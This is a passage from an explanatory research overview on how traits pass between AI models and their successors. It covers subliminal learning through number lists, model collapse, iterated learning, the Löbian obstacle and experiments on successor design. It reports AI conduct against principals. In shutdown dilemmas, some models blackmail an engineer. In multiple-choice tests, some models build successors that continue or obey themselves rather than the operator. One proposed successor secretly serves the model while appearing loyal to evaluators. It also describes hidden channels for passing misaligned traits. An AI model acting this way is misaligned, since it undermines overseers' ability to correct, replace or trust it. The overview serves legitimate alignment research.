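Researchers have run small versions of such a test, and some trained models resemble their trainers in ways not visible in the training data. A student model trained only on lists of numbers can pick up its teacher's preference for a particular animal. Yet much of a parent's knowledge can be lost in one generation, even when the training aims to preserve it. What the offspring inherits depends partly on the channel that connects it to its parent.

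### What each channel carries

| Channel | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact wording, if the parent copies it | Anything the parent leaves out |
| Memory | Facts and lessons that the parent recorded and handed over | Everything it did not record |
| Training data that the parent writes or selects | Behaviour that the examples show often, and sometimes preferences they don't visibly show | Rare knowledge, and behaviour that the examples don't cover |
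| Imitation of the parent's outputs, including its probabilities for each next token | Common behaviour, and some of what the parent would say less often | Much of what the parent does in situations that the student never practised |
| Copied weights | Everything the model learned in training | The instructions and memory, unless the parent copies them too |

A parent can pass on text exactly, but the same text can have a different effect on another model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved code did. Training passes on behaviour only approximately, but what the student learns becomes part of its weights, so exact copies of those weights will keep it.

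A lineage can also change the channel through which it passes on a trait. If an agent fine-tuned a copy of its model on its own notes, information first stored in memory would pass to later generations through the weights.

### How small losses add up

If each offspring keeps a trait with probability *r*, and a lost trait never returns, the trait survives *n* generations with probability *r<sup>n</sup>*:

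| Probability of keeping the trait | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Generations until it is as likely lost as kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 693 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |

A combination of traits is less likely to survive intact than any one of them. If each of 20 traits independently has a 99% chance of surviving a generation, there is an 82% chance that all 20 survive one generation and a 13% chance that they all survive ten.

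Selection can slow these losses by removing offspring that lack the trait. Lost traits can also return, for example because every model in the lineage learns from the same human texts. Suppose a lineage loses a trait with probability *a* in each generation and regains it with probability *b*. In the long run, it will have the trait this often:

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, that is 75% of the time, whether or not the first ancestor had the trait. A trait may therefore be common after many generations for reasons unrelated to the first ancestor.

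### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt that says it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists such as "192, 437, 362".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
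4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but doesn't receive the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the same favourite animal as its teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that computer code and written reasoning can also carry traits, and that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a preference for owls.

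The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students received 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training could change every weight, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When training changed only a very small set of added weights, called an *adapter*, the figure was 87%. Penalizing large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect, as did using more lists, though repeating the same lists did not have the same result.

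Feng and colleagues suspect that restrictions on training make a student more susceptible to unwanted influence, because the restrictions favour simple changes. A slight shift towards loving cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's lists than thousands of separate adjustments.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by *Δ<sub>T</sub>*. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. For a student that minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the overlap between the two changes is approximately:

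*Δ<sub>S</sub>* · *Δ<sub>T</sub>* = *η* × |*J Δ<sub>T</sub>*|² ≥ 0

Here *J* describes how strongly each weight affects the outputs the student imitates, and *η* sets the size of the student's step. Because a square cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step will increase the student's preference for them too, or leave it unchanged.

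A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait by learning to write the same number. The model's fondness for owls is *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Both weights start at 0 in teacher and student. Training the teacher to love owls raises its *a* to 1, so it now writes 1. The student is then trained to write 1 too. Since both weights affect its number equally, each rises to 0.5, and the student ends up half as fond of owls as the teacher. If the student were a different model, its number might depend on *b* and a third weight, *c*, and learning to write 1 would leave its fondness for owls at 0.

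The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested how far it extends, using small networks that recognised handwritten digits. Students trained only on their teachers' responses to random noise still became good at recognising digits. Their accuracy rose as the teachers learned more, then fell once the teachers had moved too far from the shared starting point.

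Traits do not always pass to the student even when it shares a starting point with its teacher. In a second experiment, Zhang and Chen used teachers that recognised both digits and clothes, and trained them to confuse trousers with sandals. Students imitated only the teachers' answers about digits. In a small, basic network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher did. In network designs common in image recognition, the confusion hardly passed at all, because it barely affected the teachers' answers about digits.

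Language models seem to pass on preferences through a similar trace. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. As the student trains on the teacher's number lists, its activity shifts in a similar direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost nothing passed to the student. Cancelling it in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

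This also helped predict which preferences would pass to students. For each of 16 animals, the team added the relevant shift directly to an untrained model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the shift never changed the model's stated preference, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either.

### Must teacher and student share a base model?

Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists carry a preference only between models with the same base. Later work supports a weaker version of this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. These are the results for different degrees of relatedness:

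| Relation between teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than any control did | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different network design | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference also passed between models that did not share a base, but far less often and much more weakly. In one family of models, the strongest transfer between different models often required long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

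Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, each appearing as often as it did among the teacher's first numbers. These lists still carried 40 to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another. So a teacher's preference for an animal sometimes shows up partly in which numbers it writes most often, though no reader would connect those numbers with the animal.

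Relatedness mattered less when students learned from probabilities. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up the preference more strongly from the unrelated teacher than from a teacher based on its own model. This is partly because the probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. Removing these names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation to turn base models into assistants, so this result may be more relevant to real successors than the results from number lists.

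A trainer can pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. *Logit-linear selection*, a method that Feng and colleagues also tested, starts with existing pairs of better and worse answers. It calculates how much more strongly a model would favour the better answer if it were prompted to love owls, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the preference. The agents that fine-tuned models in PostTrainBench mostly used public datasets, so their choice of data could in principle have passed on some of their traits. But choosing a dataset for its general quality filters far less strongly than scoring every pair for one preference.

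### A trait that appears only in the right setting

An inherited preference can be hard to find because it can be strong under one system prompt and weak under others. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the students as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With no system prompt, it did so in 13.0%, compared with 8.9% for a model without this training. With a prompt that identified it as Qwen, the figure was 0.9%.

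Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and occurs only with adapters of a suitable size. Feng and colleagues corrected the claim about size, finding that the smallest adapters passed on the most once they tuned the learning rate separately for each size. But whether a student shows the teacher's preference depends on the prompt, so a developer who tests a successor under only one prompt could miss the preference entirely. It depends on the question too, since many students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal when they had to reply in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

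Traits could also spread between models that are not parent and offspring. bturtel suggests in *Darwin's LLMs* that a model might post harmless-looking text online that later influences other models. That text would be a tiny part of their training data, and many of them would have a different base model, so the experiments give little reason to expect a strong effect.

### Knowledge that disappears

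Rare knowledge is harder to pass on than a simple preference. Suppose a child learns how often to use each word from a sample of 100 words that its parent wrote. A word that the parent uses 1% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, neither the child nor its descendants will ever use it.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that generative models lose information when each generation trains on the previous one's output, a process they called *model collapse*. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines its extreme form, "total collapse", as the point at which a model assigns all its probability to one token. The process resembles genetic drift, because chance determines which rare items appear in the next generation's training data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes it as a random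 walk of the model's parameters, which a systematic error in training speeds up.

Later work found that collapse depends on throwing away the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) added each generation's output to a growing collection that kept the human data, and the models did not collapse. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), however, the collection fills up with generated text, so the final model performs worse than one trained only on human data. Adding new human data in every generation also prevents collapse.

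Collapse therefore mainly threatens closed lineages, such as those in which every model learns only from its parent's writing. The child in Hintze's teaching experiment, which lost most of its parent's harder programming skills, was the first step in such a lineage. Human data would restore general knowledge and rare words, but not a trait peculiar to one parent, because it never contained that trait.

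### Chains that return to the learners' assumptions

Long chains of learners can also change in a predictable direction. In *iterated learning*, each learner studies examples from the previous one and then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied learners that follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. They proved that the chain eventually reflects the learners' *prior*, meaning what they assumed before seeing any examples, regardless of what the first teacher knew.

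Suppose every model in a chain starts by assuming that 80% of writers are formal and 20% are casual. Formal writers end 90% of their letters with "Yours sincerely" and the rest with "Cheers", while casual writers do the reverse. Each model reads one letter from its parent, calculates the probability of each style, and adopts a style at random with those probabilities. The first parent is casual.

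1. After "Cheers", the probability that the parent is formal is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308.
2. After "Yours sincerely", it is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973.
3. A casual parent writes "Cheers" 90% of the time, so its child is formal with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.374.

Although the ancestor was casual, the probability of a formal descendant rises to 57% in the second generation, 77% in the fifth and 80% in the tenth. It then stays at 80%, the probability of formality that the models started with.

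More evidence slows this change but doesn't stop it. If each model read three letters, the first child would be formal only 11% of the time, but the chain would still end with models that are formal 80% of the time. The final rate depends on how the models choose a style. If each one adopted the more likely style after reading one letter, the chain would end at 50%.

Experiments with people fit the theory. In a study by Kalish and colleagues (2007), described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), each person learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations, the chains settled on a straight, rising line, whatever pattern they had started with. The 2026 paper notes that such dynamics also arise in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule but adjust themselves step by step to reduce their errors, as neural networks do in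 training.

The speed of the process depends on how much each generation learns. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language change with *n* possible languages and equally long training in every generation. In this model, the chain stops learning anything new within a number of rounds proportional to log *n* × log log *n*. Squaring the number of possible languages only slightly more than doubles this limit.

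*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to infer a language model's prior assumptions. The model reads examples in its context and makes predictions, which become the examples for the next round. After enough rounds, its answers should reflect its prior instead of the original examples. The paper warns that neural networks are not exact Bayesian learners, so a chain may also just lose information, as in model collapse. The mutation bias in Perez and colleagues' telephone game looks like the same tendency.

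Subliminal learning is consistent with this. The number-list experiments covered one generation, in which a student can clearly pick up its teacher's preference. The theory predicts that the preference would fade over many generations of teaching unless it helped the models that had it to reproduce or matched what the models already tended to do. Other inherited information can also last because it is useful. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes experiments in which artificial languages degenerated when learners only had to pass them on, but stayed expressive when learners also had to use them to communicate.

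### Do values survive further training?

Developers train models to behave well, then often train them further for other purposes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what makes good behaviour last. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. To produce these examples, the team gave Claude extra instructions, such as a commitment to honesty, and removed those instructions before training. The cat experiment also removed its instructions before training, but in this one anyone could see the trait in the text.

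Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. The most important step in making the smaller set was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the parent model to draft the conversations, partly because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

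To see whether the improvement lasted, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve. But this was an easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning also aimed to make the models less harmful. It does not show that the values would survive training that rewarded the opposite, and the team does not believe its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

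Good behaviour also didn't always carry over to new situations. Training directly on test-like dilemmas improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalise better than training directly on test-like dilemmas, but even with these, the beliefs the model attributed to Claude differed from those it reported as its own.

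Further training can unintentionally remove good behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned in many unrelated situations. The model that Irregular's agent retrained also stopped refusing something it had previously refused. An agent that trains its successor for a narrow job could therefore pass on the skill but lose the safeguards, and a test of the skill would not reveal the loss.

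One proposed remedy is to penalise the new model when its answers differ from the original model's. Soligo and colleagues (2026) used such a penalty to confine a model's misalignment to the narrow task on which they had trained it. However, a similar penalty strengthened hidden preferences in Feng and colleagues' tests, so the penalty could protect a successor's values while making it more open to hidden influence from its trainer.

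### Which traits last?

Copying the weights or text that carry a trait is the safest way to preserve it. When a successor has to learn from its parent instead, common behaviour passes on best, especially if the base model already tends toward it. Rare facts and difficult skills fade first. Values can last through further training when the model learns the reasons behind them and the new training doesn't reward the opposite. However, a value learned in only one kind of situation may not appear in others.

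Simple preferences are the most likely to pass unnoticed, especially between models built on the same base model. Removing mentions of a preference from the training data won't reliably stop it from passing. To find it, a developer would have to test the successor itself, under several system prompts and with questions that don't mention the preference.

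## What changes when the parent designs its offspring?

An agent that writes its offspring's instructions, code or training data can change them on purpose, which animals cannot do with their genes. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, illustrated the difference with a giraffe. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not give its calves longer necks, contrary to what Lamarck supposed. But a giraffe that could edit genes might realise that longer necks would be useful and engineer them in its offspring.

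Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would appear within 50 to 100 years. At first, people would edit the organisms' genomes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. As the organisms became more intelligent, they could take over the editing. Farmer and Belin expected this to make evolution extremely fast. They cited human culture as a precedent, since it changes much faster than genes because people pass on what they have learned and design new things deliberately.

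### Three sources of improvement

Suppose an agent summarises news articles, and its offspring inherit the length of its summaries. Readers prefer shorter summaries than the agent writes. The lineage could adapt in three ways:

- *Blind mutation:* Copying errors make some offspring write longer summaries and others shorter ones. Readers keep using the agents with shorter summaries, which therefore leave more copies.
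- *Inheritance of what was learned:* The agent notices that readers stop after 200 words and shortens its own summaries. Its offspring start at 200 words.
- *Directed variation:* Before creating an offspring, the agent drafts five versions with different lengths and layouts, tests them on old articles and keeps the best. The offspring may have a layout that its parent never used.

With blind mutation, the lineage adapts only because some agents leave more offspring than others. In the other two cases, the offspring can be better than their parent before selection acts on them.

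### Separating selection from design

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these effects. It gives the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × *Δz*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the value of a parent's trait, *w* is its number of offspring, and *w̄* is the average number of offspring per parent. *Δz* is how much the offspring's average trait value differs from their parent's. The first term measures selection, and its covariance (Cov) is positive when parents with higher trait values tend to have more offspring. The second term measures *transmission*, the changes between parents and their own offspring, averaged (E) over the parents.

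The two terms can cancel, as they do in this population of two parents:

| Parent | Trait | Number of offspring | Trait of each offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

1. The parents' average trait is 0.7, and they have 1.5 offspring on average.
2. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages: (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 2 − 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.1. Dividing by 1.5 gives a selection term of about +0.067.
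3. A's two offspring are each 0.1 below their parent, and B's is unchanged. The transmission term is therefore (2 × −0.1 + 1 × 0) / 2 / 1.5, or about −0.067.
4. The total change is zero. The offspring have traits of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, which also average 0.7.

The two averages are equal because A's changes to its offspring exactly cancelled the effect of A leaving more of them, so comparing only the averages would miss both effects. If A had raised both of its offspring to 1.0, the average would have risen to 0.833, half of the rise coming from selection and half from A's changes. Design can also change a population without any selection. If every parent had one offspring and improved it by 0.1, the average would rise by 0.1.

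On average, mutation contributes to the transmission term of the Price equation only if it is biased. Applying the equation to Vallinder and Hughes's study of cooperation could therefore separate the effect of which agents survived (selection) from that of how the models rewrote the survivors' advice (transmission).

The equation is a form of accounting. It holds for any population with parents and offspring, so it cannot predict what the next generation will be like or explain why a parent made its changes.

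### How much faster is design?

Predicting speeds requires a model of how each kind of change works. Lo and Zhao built one around a choice between two actions. For example, a plant's seeds can sprout early, which works only in wet years, or late, which works only in dry ones. If 80% of years are wet, a lineage whose seeds all sprout early grows quickly until the first dry year wipes it out. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 80% of its seeds sprout early.

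Let *p* be the best proportion and *f* the proportion that a lineage actually has. Lo and Zhao call the growth it loses per generation its *growth regret*:

growth regret = *p* ln(*p* / *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*))

This expression is also the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the best proportion is 0.8 and the actual one is 0.5, growth regret is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. After ten generations, the lineage would typically be about a seventh of the size it could have reached. Small deviations slow growth only slightly, because regret grows roughly with the square of the deviation.

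Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that the best proportion moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and all the others have the old one. The population can adapt in three ways:

- *Darwinian:* Each lineage keeps its behaviour. The well-adapted lineage grows faster until it dominates.
- *Lamarckian:* Selection continues, but the others also learn. In each generation, they close 10% of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
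- *Agent-directed:* Before learning, the others also generate variants of their behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half of it, and an evaluator keeps the best.

In 200,000 simulations, the average number of generations needed was:

| Mechanism | Until 10% of the initial regret remained | Until 1% remained |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
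| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. It grows about 8% faster per generation than the others, so starting from one in 10,000, it needs about 114 generations to make up half the population. If it had started at a tenth of the population, it would have needed only about 27. Learning avoids this wait because the other lineages can improve without being replaced.

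Lamarckian adaptation isn't always faster than Darwinian adaptation in the long run. It is faster only if learning closes more than this share of the gap in each generation:

1 − e<sup>−*Δ*</sup>

Here *Δ* is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. In this example *Δ* is 0.081, so the share must exceed 7.8%, and 10% is just enough. Slower learning would make the final stage of adaptation slower than under selection alone. As the other lineages learn, the well-adapted lineage loses the advantage that would have let it replace them, and the population improves only as fast as those lineages learn.

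In Lo and Zhao's model, agent-directed adaptation is always faster than Lamarckian adaptation because search adds to learning without interfering with it. They prove that when learning is fast enough, agent-directed adaptation is the fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian adaptation. This ranking applies to both the long-run rate and the average time needed to reach any sufficiently strict target.

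### Why more variants help less on hard problems

In this model, a problem is hard if even the best variant can close only a small part of the gap. Each variant's success is random, so trying more of them makes it likelier that one will come close to the maximum. But none can exceed it. The average share of the gap that remains after one round of search is:

| Most that one variant can close | 1 variant | 10 variants | 100 variants |
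|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gap | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Half the gap | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| A tenth of the gap | 95% | 91% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of variants cuts the remaining gap by a large factor on the easiest problem, but going from 10 variants to 100 makes almost no difference on the hardest, where the agent needs more rounds.

If only the speed of adaptation matters, an agent should still make as many variants as it can run at once. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. But if the resources each variant uses also matter, the agent should make fewer variants on harder problems. Suppose a round of learning closes 10% of the gap and each variant uses a tenth as many resources. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the agent uses the fewest resources by making six variants per round if one variant can close the whole gap,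 three if it can close half, and two if it can close a tenth.

### Faster progress towards the wrong behaviour

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Suppose the best proportion is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards variants for getting close to 0.5. The agents' offspring then approach 0.5, where their growth regret stays at 0.19. Having more variants gets them there sooner but doesn't reduce that regret. Measured against the evaluator's target, however, their regret falls towards zero as quickly as it would if the target were correct.

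Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the well-adapted lineage has the best behaviour and outgrows the misguided one. Small errors take longest to correct because they slow growth much less in each generation. If the well-adapted lineage starts at one in 10,000 and its rivals have settled at 0.5, it catches up in about 48 generations. If they have settled at 0.79, it needs about 30,000 generations.

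Selection can correct a parent's design errors only if real success determines which agents reproduce. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the test score guides design and also influences which agents have offspring, so a fault in the test misdirects both.

Several other assumptions limit what the model can say about AI systems:

- Every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, and the evaluator always picks the closest. Real changes often bring no improvement, as in AIDE² and Promptbreeder.
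- Behaviour is a single number, so an improvement in one skill cannot damage another.
- A lineage with the best behaviour exists from the start, and no mutation occurs. If that lineage were missing, the Darwinian population could never adapt.
- The environment changes only once, and everyone in a generation faces the same conditions.

The model is therefore most useful for showing which quantities matter, such as how much of the gap one attempt can close. Its estimate of six generations instead of 145 is not a forecast for AI agents, and a generation that trains several models could take far longer than one that copies a file.

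### Can a parent prove that its offspring will act well?

Before releasing an offspring, a parent might want to know that the design is safe. Tests can show how the offspring behaves in the situations tested, but if it is more capable than its parent, the parent cannot work out in advance everything it will do. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals. They called these agents *tiling* because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

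Imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The obvious argument in favour goes like this:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Löbian obstacle*. Since parent and successor share a logic, the parent would have to prove that its own logic never proves anything false. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove that any proof it gives of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that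 statement.

The reason resembles the puzzle sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Let X be any statement, and suppose the logic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true".

1. Take a sentence K that means "If K is provable, then X is true." Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose K is provable. The logic can then also prove that K is provable. Combining this with K gives a proof of X.
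3. By the starting assumption, a provable X is true. So if K is provable, X is true.
4. That is exactly what K means, so the logic has just proved K.
5. K is therefore provable, and it follows that X is true.

X can be any statement, including "0 = 1" or "deleting the backups is safe". A logic that could prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for every X could therefore prove anything, which would make its proofs worthless.

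According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post that disputes the obstacle's importance, an agent can trust only a successor whose logic is strictly weaker than its own. That successor could in turn trust only a still weaker one, so the lineage would lose reasoning power with every generation.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the parent must vouch for every judgement its successor might ever make. One way to avoid this is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. In an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

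### Partial answers

One reply is that an agent could believe its logic is sound without proving it, as mathematicians do. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that this belief would extend to proofs by any other agent with the same logic. A commenter objects that adding the belief only creates a new, stronger logic. This new logic can prove the old one's soundness but not its own, so an agent with the belief can trust only successors without it, and the logic still weakens with each generation.

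A different approach changes the rules of the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include sentences about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can also require less than a full guarantee. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an agent accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor will not fail sooner than the agent would. Under this rule, it accepts exact copies of itself and some modified versions. The rule works only if the logic is sound, which the agent still cannot prove.

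The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. They first consider an agent that chooses a single plan covering every situation it might face. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by changing itself.

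But no powerful agent could plan everything in advance, and if it did, its later self would have nothing left to decide. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button, then choose again with its memory of the first press erased. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too and earns $5 instead of $10. The proof has to assume that the agent avoids such traps. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying and present their results as sketches.

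A third way to ask for less is to limit how far ahead the parent looks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) judges a successor by its behaviour over a fixed number of simulated steps. A program can always complete this check, but the result doesn't cover later steps.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program that checks successors, even a separate one, can approve every real improvement and reject everything else if the agents it checks can refer to themselves. The proof uses an agent that performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

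A checker can still avoid approving anything harmful if it sometimes rejects good changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a checker that accepts a change only after proving it safe. For a system to keep improving safely forever, the risks of all its accepted changes must add up to a finite total, while the expected number of improvements must grow without limit. A constant 1% risk per change fails the first condition, because about one in every hundred accepted changes will be unsafe for as long as the process continues. A checker that requires proof avoids this risk, but it fails the second condition if it eventually finds too few changes that it can prove safe.

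These results limit how certain a parent can be, but they don't prevent it from building successors. Today's agents rely on tests instead of proofs.

### Do models steer their successors towards their own goals?

A parent that designs its offspring might preserve its own goals in them, even when its developers want different ones. In Price equation terms, it would keep *Δz* close to zero for its goals while perhaps raising its offspring's abilities. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists this as a risk to test for. The warning signs include recommending training decisions that preserve the current model's traits, and arguing against safety changes that would alter its behaviour.

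The most direct test comes from Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short conversations about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was its goal, and so on. The training texts contained no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then described a situation in which the model had built a more capable successor and was about to retire. The model had to choose what the successor would be:

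| What "I" referred to | A continuation of the model | Independent, but obeys the model first | Independent, and follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor can share its parent's family, goal or preferences, but it cannot be the same running process. Models trained to identify with something a successor could share were much more likely to make the successor a continuation of themselves.

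In another question, the model could adjust a set of training data that promoted six views of what "I" means. The fine-tuned models allocated half of the data to their own view in 67 to 88% of answers. The original models also favoured one view in 67% of answers, but fine-tuning changed which view the models favoured.

The 96% figure for the original models depends on the options offered. In a third question, the models could give the successor either their own preferences or different ones, and no option mentioned the operator. The original models chose their own preferences 98% of the time. They may have seen no reason to change them, but the answers show that a model can defer to its operator in one question and preserve its own traits in another.

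Hao and Ho caution that all of these were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. No model had tools or trained anything, and the researchers ran each fine-tuning only once. A question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has the same limitation. The model chooses between a successor that adopts its developers' goals and one that secretly serves the model's own goals while appearing loyal to evaluators. The second option openly describes deception, so the answer the developers would want is easy to identify.

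In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models made real changes to themselves, though only to their system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. With each new version, the model also wrote a message to its successor explaining the changes. Depending on the run, the model was told to do anything it liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better.

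Over 54 runs, all six models repeatedly wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts. In one GPT-4o run, these values remained after 100 changes, although the wording kept changing. The models differed much more in when they stopped. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11%.

Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the behavior of the models. The same weights might also have produced similar text without any inheritance, as with the link checker's files. Giving the prompt to a different model partway through would test this.

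A model could also pass on its values without planning to. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' own values silently shape their answers. If the same happens when a model writes or grades training data, its successor could move towards those values.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a still less deliberate way for models to influence their successors. New models learn from large amounts of text that earlier models wrote, and from what people say about those models online, so one generation may resemble the last even if no model intended this. To detect deliberate steering, researchers could have agents build real successors, with some agents knowing that the successor would replace them and others believing that they were training an unrelated model. Researchers could then compare the models that the two groups built.

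## What does selection favour when nobody sets the goal?

A population of agents can change in a direction that neither the agents nor their developers chose, simply because some variants leave more copies than others. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market is the most direct test of this with language models. An earlier example of mutation bias came from the version of this market without selection.

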